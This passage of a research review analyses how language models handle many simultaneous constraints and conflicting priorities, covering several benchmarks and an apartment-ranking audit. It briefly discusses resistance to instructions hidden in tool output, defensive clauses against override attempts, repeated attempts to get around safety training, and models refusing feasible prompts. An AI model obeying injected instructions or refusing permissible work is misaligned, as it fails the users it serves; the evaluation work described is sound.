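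A fall like this could simply mean that longer prompts happened to contain harder conditions. Vasileva took several steps to rule that out:

- The settings of each condition, such as a target of 40 to 60 words, came from the same range at every prompt length.
- The conditions in long prompts were no harder, judged by how often models met them alone, than those in short prompts.
- The easiest, middle and hardest thirds of the prompts all fell to about the same low level by five or six conditions.
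- The order of the conditions in the prompt was random, and a condition's position had almost no effect on whether models met it.

Another program rejected combinations that no text could satisfy. It threw out about 32% of the candidate sets of four conditions and 98% of the sets of twelve. The long prompts therefore come from the small minority of sets whose conditions are compatible.

Success fell about twice as fast for structural conditions, such as an exact number of sentences, and ordering conditions, such as sentences of increasing length, as it did for conditions on which words or letters to use. The largest drops were generally in conditions that a model has to track throughout the text, unlike a required word, which only has to appear once. When every word had to be different, answers scored 78.6% with partial credit, but only 28.4% passed.

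Vasileva concludes that reliable performance ends at five or six conditions, and notes a resemblance to the limits of human working memory. But that number depends heavily on how hard the conditions are. o3-mini met all ten of ManyIFEval's instructions 78% of the time, because each was much easier for it. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, up to 160 rules at once. None produced a perfect answer with 80 rules, though they may still have followed most of them. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of following each rule would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time.

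### A weaker model or a harder task

Vasileva's controls show that the conditions were equally hard on their own, but not that the combinations were equally hard. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that tests of this kind can't distinguish a model's limits from the growing difficulty of the task. Even compatible conditions apply to the same text, so each new one leaves fewer ways to satisfy the rest.

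To avoid this, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini streams of random words and rules such as "replace lake with stone". Each rule affects only its own word, so adding rules doesn't make the earlier ones harder to follow. The model handled about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements right. That figure isn't comparable with Vasileva's threshold, which requires a perfect answer. But accuracy fell as the number of rules grew, so some of the loss comes from the model rather than the task.

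Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main reason success falls as conditions accumulate. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that adding constraints made models worse at the underlying task, such as a maths problem, while lengthening the instructions had a negligible effect.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some pairs of constraints help each other and others conflict, while Vasileva found almost no such pairs. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Purpura and colleagues draw up to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, which includes answering in JSON (a data format), organizing the text into lists and writing two or three paragraphs. Vasileva removed incompatible combinations before testing. Purpura and colleagues' pairwise score is also the share of answers that meet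 both constraints, so two easy constraints would score well together even if neither helped the other.

### Whether the failures are independent

The headline figures don't fit Vasileva's description of the failures as nearly independent. If the failures were nearly independent, the all-conditions rate would be approximately the product of the per-condition rates. A rate of 41% on each of eight conditions would give $0.41^8$, or less than 0.1%, but models met all eight 5.7% of the time, roughly 70 times as often.

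Averaging over unequal models explains part of the gap. If one model meets each condition 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their average per-condition rate is 50%, and $0.5^8$ is 0.4%. But the better model would meet all eight conditions 43% of the time, so their average success rate on all eight would be about 21.5%. Vasileva's models differed almost as much. At eight conditions, the per-condition rate was 80.2% for GPT-5.5 and 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and about three-quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5.

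Prompts also differ in difficulty. A model may often meet a set of easy conditions, such as avoiding a certain word or writing without digits, but hardly ever meet a set that includes an exact character count. This variation raises the joint rate above the product of the per-condition rates, even for a single model. With six conditions, GPT-5.5 had a per-condition rate of 85.8%. Multiplying that rate across all six gives 40%, but the model met all six at least half the time.

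Differences between conditions within one prompt can have the opposite effect, making the prediction too high. If a model meets one condition every time and another half the time, its average rate is 75%. Squaring that gives a predicted rate of 56% for meeting both, but the model can't meet both more than 50% of the time. This may be why several predictions in the ManyIFEval table based on the average rate across ten conditions are slightly too high.

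The rest of the gap comes from failures that occur together. Vasileva measured this for pairs of conditions with *phi*, a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes. For conditions $A$ and $B$:

$$\varphi = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\,P(B)\,(1-P(B))}}$$

Phi is 0 if success on one condition is unrelated to success on the other, and positive if the two tend to be met or missed together. Its mean over 601 pairs of conditions was 0.067, and only one pair was below −0.05. Phi was highest for conditions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. Phi for that pair was 0.501.

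A phi of 0.067 makes little difference to one pair. If a model meets each of two conditions 41% of the time, its chance of meeting both rises from 16.8% to 18.4%. But eight conditions form 28 pairs. A beta-binomial model, which Harada and colleagues also tried, can estimate the combined effect by letting a language model's reliability vary from answer to answer. If every pair has a phi of 0.067, the chance of meeting all eight conditions rises from under 0.1% to about 0.5%. Applying the same correlation to each of the 15 language models separately gives an average of about 2.7%, nearly half the rate Vasileva observed.

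Some models probably had much stronger correlations than that. Vasileva took the median phi across models for each pair, which hides a few unusual models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts they failed, and a refusal fails most conditions at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted the required answer tags in about half its responses, so the program scored its working along with its answer, which could also make many conditions fail together.

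Vasileva also reports that models succeed more often than independence predicts, by 26.4 points with one condition and about one point with twelve. Vasileva calls this difference "synergy", but considers it an artifact of the base rates rather than a strategy that models use. The prediction multiplies each condition's average success rate over prompts of all lengths, and those averages are well below the rate for a condition on its own. This is why synergy appears even with one condition, where it should be zero because there is nothing to combine. A better baseline would use each model's success rates at the same number of conditions.

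The product model therefore explains why the all-conditions rate falls much faster than the per-condition rate, but it can badly underestimate how often language models succeed. A forecast should use rates measured on the language model in question, with the intended number of conditions.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways of improving the results, each on three models. The first was to tell the model to plan before writing. Compared with a control prompt of the same length, this made almost no difference to how fast the per-condition rate fell. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse, dropping below 50% at seven conditions instead of eight. The models mostly wrote the plans, so ignoring the instruction can't explain the lack of improvement.

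Allowing a longer output helped one model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three conditions to five in the control run, which didn't ask for a plan. This qualifies the finding about planning, because asking a model for a plan is different from giving it room to reason when it has been trained to use that room. In ManyIFEval, o3-mini met all ten instructions 53% of the time at low reasoning effort and 78% at high effort.

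Vasileva also had models check and revise their own answers. The share of answers that met every condition rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the lowest starting share, and by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5. It did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

In the last experiment, models made five attempts at each prompt, and one perfect answer among the five counted as a success. If a model has probability $p$ of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is

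$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

For a $p$ of 30%, the predicted success rate is 83%, a gain of 53 points. The predicted gains for the three models peaked at 51 to 54 points, but the actual gains were only 22 to 24. Nearly all the attempts had different wording, yet they tended to fail on the same prompts.

Differences between prompts also limit how much repeated attempts help. If a model always succeeds on 30% of prompts and never on the rest, its average success rate is 30% and extra attempts don't raise it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a milder version of this in maths problems and in efforts to get around models' safety training. With repeated attempts, results on any single problem improved quickly, but the average over all problems improved more slowly because a few very hard ones remained.

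Five attempts are also useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer. Checking a word count is easy, but checking a ranking requires the facts about each item and a clear rule for applying the priorities. A user who has both could use a program to sort the items instead.

### From texts to rankings

Vasileva's test contains one task close to ranking, in which a model receives comparisons between pairs of items and has to list all the items in order. Its scores may be too low, because in a small audit of near misses, about 27% of the failures were correct orders in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

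The larger difficulty is that the correct order in MCRank may break some of the conditions, so the closest equivalent to meeting them all is to order correctly every pair that each condition decides. For the five cities, the correct order was Montreal, Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin. If a model puts Berlin first and keeps the others in order, all three conditions fail, because the model gets wrong one pair decided by the high-priority condition, two decided by the medium and one decided by the low.

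In a ranking, failures and successes are both more closely linked than in most text tasks. If each of the 21 pairs in a seven-item list had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole order would be right only 11% of the time. But an order is correct whenever its six neighbouring pairs are correct, and if those six had independent 90% chances, it would be right 53% of the time. Treating every pair as a separate trial would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a longer list.

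Steps in a procedure can be linked in a similar way. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test of how well teams of models establish a way to communicate, teams succeeded 79% of the time on a basic task with one wire to cut. If each cut were independent, they would have succeeded 31% of the time with five wires, but they managed 52%, because a team could reuse the method it had worked out for the first cut. A model ranking items could likewise apply the same understanding of the priorities, right or wrong, to every item.

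GPT-4's results on MCRank also suggest that multiplying the success rates for single conditions doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-4 fully sorted seven short items by size or birthday correctly 57% of the time on average when that was the only condition, and it met a single positional condition 39.5% of the time. Multiplying these gives about 23% for lists that combine the two, and the added character count should make no difference. But GPT-4 got at most 4% of these lists right, even assuming they produced every correct answer in that scenario. Multiplication also can't explain why its accuracy fell when it received a low-priority condition that left the correct order unchanged, since such a condition adds no requirement to fail.

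Interference between conditions therefore deserves at least as much attention in ranking as the number of conditions. A direct test would keep the items the same and add conditions that don't change their correct order, first without priority labels and then with them. If accuracy fell only when the labels appeared, the model would have a problem with priorities. If it fell in both cases, the extra conditions themselves would be lowering accuracy.

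## Whether models follow the stated priority when instructions conflict

The recruiter's request calls for up to three abilities. The model may need to notice that two conditions disagree about Okafor (*detection*). It has to rank Okafor last, because the condition that puts Okafor there has priority (*resolution*). It might also explain that this is why the most experienced candidate is at the bottom (*disclosure*). A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It can even resolve a conflict without detecting it, because a stable sort by each condition in turn, from lowest priority to highest, produces the right order without checking whether the conditions disagree.

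Each ability needs its own test. For detection, researchers can give a model prompts with and without a conflict and ask, yes or no, whether each contains one. For resolution, they can give it two incompatible instructions, state which one has priority, and then swap the priority. For disclosure, they can give it conflicting instructions without pointing out the conflict and check whether the answer mentions it. Nearly all the tests below use instructions about the form or content of a text, so they provide only indirect evidence about ranking.

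### Noticing a conflict

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, used the same material to test whether models detect conflicts and whether they disclose them. They wrote 100 simple requests, such as one for an email, and had GPT-4o add requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then selected some of these requirements and wrote a contradictory one for each, so a request for an email of exactly five sentences might also require at least ten. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. Adding one contradictory requirement at a time to the end of a request produced 864 prompts with a single conflict each.

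To test detection, He and colleagues asked each model whether a prompt contained conflicting requirements. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. He et al. compare these scores with 49.4% for random guessing. But a model that always answered yes would get about 66%, because it would catch every conflict and be right about half the time. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B (65.9%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (67.1%) could barely tell prompts with a conflict from those without one.

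Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to notice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 74.6% on them, compared with 92.7% on conflicts between requirements of the same kind. In one of the harder conflicts, the text must avoid the word "unforgettable" but open with a phrase that contains it. Conflicts in a ranking usually take more work to find than this one, because they depend on the items being ranked as well as the wording. A high score on *ConInstruct* may therefore overstate how well a model would notice conflicts in a ranking.

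### Telling the user

Models that can detect a conflict often don't mention it. When a prompt contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5% of the time. Of the six models in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict most often, but still in only 45% of cases, asking the user to clarify in 36% and choosing a solution itself and saying so in 9%. The gap between detecting and mentioning conflicts was clearest in Qwen2.5-32B. When prompts contained more than two conflicts, it almost always detected a problem if asked, but it never mentioned one in a sample of 100 ordinary responses.

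Instructing a model to point out conflicts works, but it also causes false alarms. When He et al. added an instruction to check for conflicts and request clarification before answering, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of prompts with one conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of prompts with no conflict. At those rates, if one in ten prompts contained a conflict, about four in five of its clarification requests would be unnecessary.

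He et al. consider a request for clarification the best response. That is reasonable when the user hasn't said which requirement matters more. The recruiter has, so a finished list with a short note under it would be more useful than a question. MCRank can't measure whether models add such a note, because its prompts forbid explanations.

A model that mentions a conflict may still resolve it incorrectly. *Control Illusion* measured how often models mentioned conflicts and which instruction they followed when a user's instruction conflicted with the system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions and should take precedence. Llama 70B mentioned the conflict in 20.3% of its responses, more than any of the other five models. In those responses, it followed only the developer's instruction 30.7% of the time and only the user's 37.7% of the time. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict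 in 12.0% of its responses. In those, it almost never followed the user's instruction, but about half satisfied neither instruction.

### What gives way without a stated priority

When requirements conflict, a model has to drop something, whether or not anyone has ranked them. Its tendencies when there is no ranking matter because they could also override a stated priority.

One such habit is favoring whichever requirement comes later. In *ConInstruct*, adding a contradictory requirement made models less likely to meet the original one. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since no text can meet both. But for three of their nine types of conflict, He and colleagues also put the new requirement before the original, and models were more likely to follow the later one in either order.

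Not all models favour later instructions. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on later ones. They didn't study pairs of contradictory instructions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a benchmark that always put the high-priority instruction last could overstate how well some models follow priority and understate it for others.

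Models also favour some kinds of requirement over others. Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation includes 444 prompts that no text can satisfy, with no stated priority. For example, a prompt might forbid the letter "e" and require the word "telephone". For five such conflicts, the table shows how often models met each requirement and how often they met the same kind of requirement when it was the only one.

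| Usually kept | In conflict | Alone | Usually dropped | In conflict | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| Alternate sentence lengths | 56% | 87% | Make sentences steadily longer | 7% | 52% |
| Solve an ordering puzzle | 33% | 65% | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% | 47% |
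| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% | 86% | Never repeat a word | 2% | 47% |

Vasileva draws three rules from the first three rows: models prefer including something concrete to avoiding something abstract, prohibitions to requirements, and natural prose to an imposed structure. The first two rules are hard to reconcile, since models favor an inclusion over a prohibition in the first row but do the reverse in the second. For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests that models keep to whichever requirement they have put more work into, but notes that each result comes from only three prompts.

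Difficulty may be a simpler explanation, though not a complete one. The columns for each requirement alone show that, in all five rows, models kept the requirement they found easier by itself. But they were evidently also giving up something they could do, since they included the required equations 88% of the time when that was the only requirement and 4% of the time when the prompt also banned digits.

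These preferences hardly changed when Vasileva hid the conflict among two to six compatible requirements. Models still included the required words 82–89% of the time and avoided the forbidden letter at most 4% of the time.

A similar tendency could explain some of the failures on MCRank. The benchmark's high-priority condition is always positional, and GPT-4 did poorly on positional conditions even when they appeared alone. If GPT-4 followed only the conditions it handled well, it would drop the most important one regardless of the priority labels.

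### Priority that comes from the source

Most research on how models resolve conflicting instructions uses a priority based on each instruction's source. The developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank text that a tool returns, such as a web page.

*Control Illusion* swapped which of two conflicting instructions went in the system message, so that each had priority half the time. This keeps a model's preference for, say, short answers from looking like obedience. The six models tested, all from 2024, followed single instructions 74.8–90.8% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, the models' average rates of following only the one with priority ranged from 9.6% to 45.8%.

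A later experiment separates the effect of an instruction's source from the model's own preferences. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, swapping which one was in the system message and which was in the user's message. In a control, both instructions were in the user's message, so neither had priority. Every model followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, but when instructions conflicted, the rate of following the system message ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96%. Compared with the control, putting an instruction in the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it and Llama 3.1 8B 29 points less likely.

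For Llama 3.1 8B, which instruction won depended heavily on the content of the instructions. A simple classifier using only the pair of instructions, their direction and the style of their wording predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 80%, where chance is 50%. A second classifier, using the model's internal state just before it began to write, reached 97%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then altered that state during writing on four of the pairs, which raised the rate of following the system message from 13% to 53%. The model's choice is therefore partly set before the first word, but this doesn't show that the model represents which instruction should take priority.

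*IHEval* (2025) found that models did better when the high-priority instruction was worded more strictly than the conflicting one, and worse when it was worded less strictly. A fair test of priority therefore has to use equally strict wording for both instructions, or try the stricter wording at both priority levels.

Newer models handle conflicts between sources much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models upheld the system message against the user 84.6% of the time, compared with a 96.6% success rate on similar tasks without a conflict. They upheld the user's request against instructions hidden in tool output 69.6% of the time, compared with 98.3% without a conflict. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. Firmer wording helped here too. Adding clauses that told the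 model to ignore attempts to override the system message raised average compliance on direct requests from 78.3% to 93.2%.

These scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle the recruiter's list, because they measure priorities set by the source of each instruction, not priorities that the user states. A model can learn the order of sources in training because it is the same in every conversation, but it has to read the recruiter's priorities from the request, and the next request might reverse them. The model also can't use the source to rank the recruiter's conditions, because they all come from one person in one message.

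A model can completely disregard an instruction hidden in a web page, because that instruction has no authority. But it still has to apply the recruiter's medium-priority condition, which is overridden only for Okafor and determines the order of the other three candidates.

McCauley and colleagues describe a case closer to the recruiter's, in which a developer tells an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. This gives the tool's output an authority it wouldn't otherwise have. The order of precedence then depends on the instructions the model is given, as it does with labels such as "high priority". Their test excludes such cases and covers only tool output that has no authority.

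### Priority stated in the prompt

ManyIH-Bench is the closest published test to ranking. In it, individual instructions within a single message have their own priority labels. The benchmark has 427 coding problems and 426 tasks based on the instructions of real AI agents. For the coding problems, Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 groups of style rules by hand. Each problem draws on four groups, and rules can conflict only within a group. For the agent tasks, a language model picked one to four of the original instructions and wrote up to four alternatives to each, all incompatible with one another.

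Tags number each instruction's priority, and a rule at the start of the prompt explains the numbers. The model must follow as many instructions as it can and, where two conflict, obey the one with the lower number. Zhang and colleagues assigned the numbers at random, so neither the content of an instruction nor its place in the prompt reveals its priority. The coding problems have up to 12 levels of priority and the other tasks up to seven.

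One coding problem includes these four rules about the length of variable names:

| Priority | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least three characters |
| 5 | At least five characters |
| 8 | Exactly one character |
| 11 | At most two characters |

The right answer is to use names of five or more characters, because the first two rules are compatible and together override the other two. A model that obeyed only the top rule might choose a four-letter name and fail. The lexicographic rule treats lower-priority conditions similarly.

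Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although it scored 98.3% and 97.2% on the two parts of McCauley and colleagues' benchmark. Much of that gap comes from how the benchmarks are scored. McCauley and colleagues check one main requirement at a time, while Zhang and colleagues require a response to follow every instruction that still applies. On the coding problems, GPT-5.4 followed all six applicable style rules 67.9% of the time. A model that followed each rule 94% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six about 69% of the time.

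Some failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. A human review of 100 of the checks that a language model wrote for the agent tasks found that 81 were faithful to the instruction, 11 were unclear and eight were wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. But a task can depend on several checks, so the share of sound tasks could be lower than the share of sound checks.

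A better measure of the cost of conflicts comes from three versions of the coding problems:

| | 6 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules in the prompt | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Style rules that apply | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average number of conflicting pairs | 0 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Between the first version and the last, accuracy fell by between 6.8 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models had to follow six style rules in every version, so having more requirements to fail can't explain the drop. The extra rules lowered accuracy even though a correct answer ignores them. GPT-4's trouble on MCRank with a low-priority sort that changed nothing looks similar.

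Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of levels, but the number of rules and the number of conflicts also rose. The version with six levels had no conflicts, so the model could ignore the priorities. Researchers could isolate the effect of levels by testing two versions of a prompt with the same 12 rules and the same conflicts. The first would number the priorities from 1 to 12 across the whole prompt, and the second would restart the numbering within each group. The same rules would win in both versions, but the second would need fewer levels.

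Scores depended heavily on how much the models could reason. GPT-5.4 solved 15.5% of the coding problems with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort. But two Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning turned off, apparently because with it off they worked through each conflict in the visible answer. More recent models did not beat GPT-5.4's 60.9% on coding. GPT-5.6-sol got 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 got 50.4%.

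The way the prompt expresses priority also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues tried a second format in which higher numbers take priority. On the coding problems, GPT-5.4 scored 8.4 points lower with this format and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.0 points lower, while Qwen3.5-122B scored 5.9 points higher. Changing the numbers slightly without changing their order changed between 3.7% and 17.1% of each model's results from pass to fail or the reverse, though some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Still, MCRank's results with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" might not hold for numbered priorities or for a plain sentence such as "the first condition matters most".

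### A ranking test with counterbalanced priorities

The text experiments are good reason to expect that a model's preferences, the position of a condition and its wording can all interfere with a stated priority when the model ranks items. They can't show how strongly, because a condition can determine the order of some pairs of items and be overridden on others.

A direct test would give a model the same conditions and items twice, with the priorities swapped. Take the five cities and two conditions, "African cities first" and "shortest name first":

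| Higher priority | Correct order |
|---|---|
| African cities first | Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Montreal |
| Shortest name first | Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi, Montreal |

The two orders differ only on the three pairs where these conditions conflict, so those pairs measure whether a model follows the stated priority. Mistakes on the other seven pairs, which have the same correct order in both versions, suggest some other problem, such as miscounting letters.

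Suppose a model puts the African city first on 90% of the three disputed pairs when being in Africa has priority, and on 70% when name length does. Changing the stated priority moves its answers by only 20 points, and its default strongly favours the African cities. A benchmark would report a success rate of 90% if it always gave priority to being in Africa, but 30% if it always gave priority to name length. MCRank has the same weakness because its priorities are fixed.

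A third version with no stated priority would measure the model's default directly. Researchers would also need to swap the order of the two conditions in the prompt, which makes four versions with stated priorities. Three conditions would need 36 versions (6 priority orders × 6 prompt orders).

The same design can test detection by changing only the list of cities and keeping the conditions the same. In a list of Lagos, Nairobi, Montreal and Copenhagen, the African cities have the shortest names, so the two conditions agree. A model that reports a conflict for the first list but not for this one must have worked out what the conditions mean for the items. Testing disclosure would require a prompt that allows a sentence after the list, and the scoring program could check whether the model names the condition it overrode.

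## Choosing the best items from a long list under a clear priority rule

Hsuan Lo's September 2026 housing audit, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, uses a similar design with apartments instead of cities. A language model chooses five apartments from a long list for a renter who states some limits and a priority. In one experiment, Lo changed the priority but kept the renter and the list the same. The lists are much longer than MCRank's, and a program can compute the right answer from the rents and commute times in the prompt.

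### The renters and their lists

Lo wrote requests for 150 invented renters in New York. Each request gives a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms, a maximum commute and a priority, such as neighborhood first and then rent. Lo also collected 3,885 real listings and calculated the commutes from public transport timetables. For each renter, a program chose 120 listings, of which 40 met all the limits and 80 were near misses. A near miss broke exactly one limit, for example by costing 5–20% too much or having one bedroom too few.

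The prompt has one line for each apartment, with its address, rent, number of bedrooms and commute, so the model has to compare numbers but doesn't have to look anything up. It must return five apartments, best first, with a reason of fewer than 12 words for each. Lo tested OpenAI's cheap gpt-5.6-luna on all 150 renters, and OpenAI's flagship gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-opus-5 on 60 of them.

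Lo originally wanted to know whether a renter's name or a housing voucher changed the recommendations. Only one of 48 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, a small one in favor of renters with a voucher. The bigger problem affected every group of renters.

### Strict dominance and the rent gap

Suppose a renter can pay up to $3,000 a month, needs at least one bedroom, wants a commute of 40 minutes or less, and cares most about rent. The list has six apartments on it:

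| Apartment | Rent | Bedrooms | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,100 | 1 | 38 min |
| B | $2,300 | 1 | 30 min |
| C | $2,600 | 1 | 33 min |
| D | $2,800 | 1 | 18 min |
| E | $2,900 | 2 | 25 min |
| F | $2,000 | 1 | 50 min |

F is too far from work, so only the other five are suitable. *Strict dominance* here means Pareto dominance on rent, commute and bedrooms. B strictly dominates C because it is $300 cheaper, is three minutes closer to work and has the same number of bedrooms. No suitable apartment strictly dominates A, B, D or E. The *dominance rate* is the share of recommendations that another suitable apartment on the list strictly dominates.

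The *rent gap* compares the model's choices with an answer key. When rent comes first, the key is the five cheapest suitable apartments:

$$\text{rent gap} = \text{median rent of the suitable picks} - \text{median rent of the answer key}$$

In a small example, the model and the key each list three apartments. If the model picks B, C and D, the median rent of its picks is $2,600. The three cheapest suitable apartments are A, B and C, with a median of $2,300, so the rent gap is $300. The dominance rate is one in three.

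The perfect answer for this renter, A, B and C, also has a dominance rate of one in three, because B dominates C. The renter loses nothing, since B is recommended too. The dominance rate therefore overstates how often a model left out something better. A renter who wants the five cheapest apartments may have to accept some dominated ones, although Lo treats a rate of zero as the ideal.

### Good at limits, poor at comparisons

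With the plain prompt, gpt-5.6-luna broke a hard limit in 1.8% of its recommendations. Random picks would break one 66.6% of the time, because two-thirds of the apartments on each list were near misses. The model almost never went over budget (0.08%), and most of its violations were overly long commutes.

Yet 39.0% of its recommendations were strictly dominated by another suitable apartment on the list. In those cases, the best alternative was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. Random picks are dominated 55.1% of the time. The model therefore avoided 97% of the limit violations that random picking would produce, but only 29% of the dominated picks.

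A likely reason for the difference is that a model can check a limit one apartment at a time, but to tell whether an apartment is a good choice, it has to compare it with the others. Forty suitable apartments form 780 pairs.

Paying for a better model made little difference to the dominance rate. Across the 60 renters common to all three models, the rate was 37.6% for gpt-5.6-luna, 39.4% for gpt-5.6-sol and 34.3% for claude-opus-5, although a call to claude-opus-5 cost about 45 times as much as one to gpt-5.6-luna.

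Lo also reports that gpt-5.6-luna did worse than chance on rent, with an average gap of $498 compared with $261 for random picks. This is weak evidence that the model fails to find cheap apartments, because the average includes renters who put commute or neighborhood first, and a more expensive apartment may be the right choice for them. Lo at first compared the renters by priority and concluded that the models ignored what people said mattered most, but later withdrew that conclusion because each group contained different renters and had a different answer key.

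### Changing one sentence

The experiment that replaced this comparison fixes both problems. Lo gave gpt-5.6-luna the same 150 renters with the same apartments in the same order, changed only the sentence about priority, and scored every answer against the five cheapest suitable apartments.

| Priority in the prompt | Median recommended rent | Median commute | Rent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute first, then rent | $3,280 | 12.9 min | $1,251 |
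| Rent first, then commute | $2,634 | 25.2 min | $606 |
| Explicit rule: minimize rent, with commute only for ties | $2,637 | 25.2 min | $611 |

Switching the priority from commute to rent lowered the median recommended rent by $646 a month and added 12.3 minutes to the commute. The model clearly identified which condition mattered more, but its picks still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest, so the switch closed only about half the gap. In a smaller run of 50 renters with claude-opus-5, the switch lowered the rent by $688 a month and left a gap of about $593.

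The models may have picked some apartments for variety, but that alone wouldn't produce such a gap, because the median of five rents doesn't depend on how expensive the top two are. A model that picked the three cheapest apartments and added two expensive ones near work would have a rent gap of zero.

### Why a clearer rule didn't help

"Rent is the most important thing to me" could mean that rent should have a large weight, not that it should always decide, so Lo also tried the wording "Minimize monthly rent first. Use commute only to break ties within $50." This states the lexicographic rule almost exactly, but the rent gap was $3.48 higher than with the ordinary wording, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.70).

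A high p-value doesn't prove that the wording made no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a real effect can also produce a high p-value when the sample is small or the data vary a lot. They recommend an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a practical guide to the method for psychologists.

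The researcher first decides how large an effect would have to be to matter. Lo chose $50 a month, because the explicit rule itself treats smaller differences as ties. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an increase of $50 or more and a decrease of $50 or more. If *d* is the average difference and *SE* is its standard error, the test statistics are:

$$t_1 = \frac{d + 50}{SE} \qquad\qquad t_2 = \frac{d - 50}{SE}$$

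Lo's results imply a standard error of about $9, which makes the two statistics about 6.0 and −5.2. Both are well past the cutoffs of roughly 1.66 and −1.66, so the data rule out an effect of $50 in either direction. An equivalent test is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −$50 and $50. The interval runs from −$11 to $18 for Lo's results and from −$1 to $5 for claude-opus-5.

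Lo reports choosing the $50 limit in advance but did not register the plan publicly. This matters little here, because both intervals would also fit within a $20 limit.

Lo misreads one of the equivalence results. On a subset of 55 renters, gpt-5.6-luna's interval ran from −$6 to $54, and Lo says that this sample can't exclude a meaningful improvement. But a positive difference means that the explicit rule led to higher rents, so the interval allows for a meaningful worsening and is evidence against an improvement of more than about $6.

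The explicit rule also has a small flaw, because treating rents within $50 as tied can create a cycle. For example, three apartments might rent for $2,000, $2,040 and $2,080, with commutes of 30, 20 and 10 minutes. The $2,040 apartment beats the $2,000 one on commute, and the $2,080 apartment beats the $2,040 one on commute too. But the $2,000 apartment beats the $2,080 one on rent, because their rents differ by more than $50. This affects only apartments with similar rents, so it is unlikely to explain much of a $600 gap.

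### Longer lists

Lo next removed the unsuitable apartments, kept the explicit rule and varied the length of the list. This test used 100 renters and one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The model still chose five apartments, so random picks from a list of ten would include the cheapest apartment half the time. The table also gives the chance level for each length and the score corrected for chance.

| Suitable apartments on the list | Answers that include the cheapest | Chance level | Corrected score | Rent gap |
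|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | 50.0% | 87 | $111 |
| 20 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 63 | $356 |
| 40 | 57.1% | 12.5% | 51 | $465 |
| 80 | 53.5% | 6.3% | 50 | $419 |

The model performed much worse with 40 apartments than with 10, but its performance hardly changed from 40 to 80. No apartments had to be filtered out and the rule was explicit, so the difficulty was choosing the lowest rents from the list.

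The rent gaps are harder to compare across list lengths because the short lists probably kept the cheapest apartments and dropped more expensive ones, which limited how much the model could overspend. The target rent was almost the same for every length, between $1,763 and $1,797. If the short lists had been random samples of the long ones, their cheapest apartments would have cost noticeably more.

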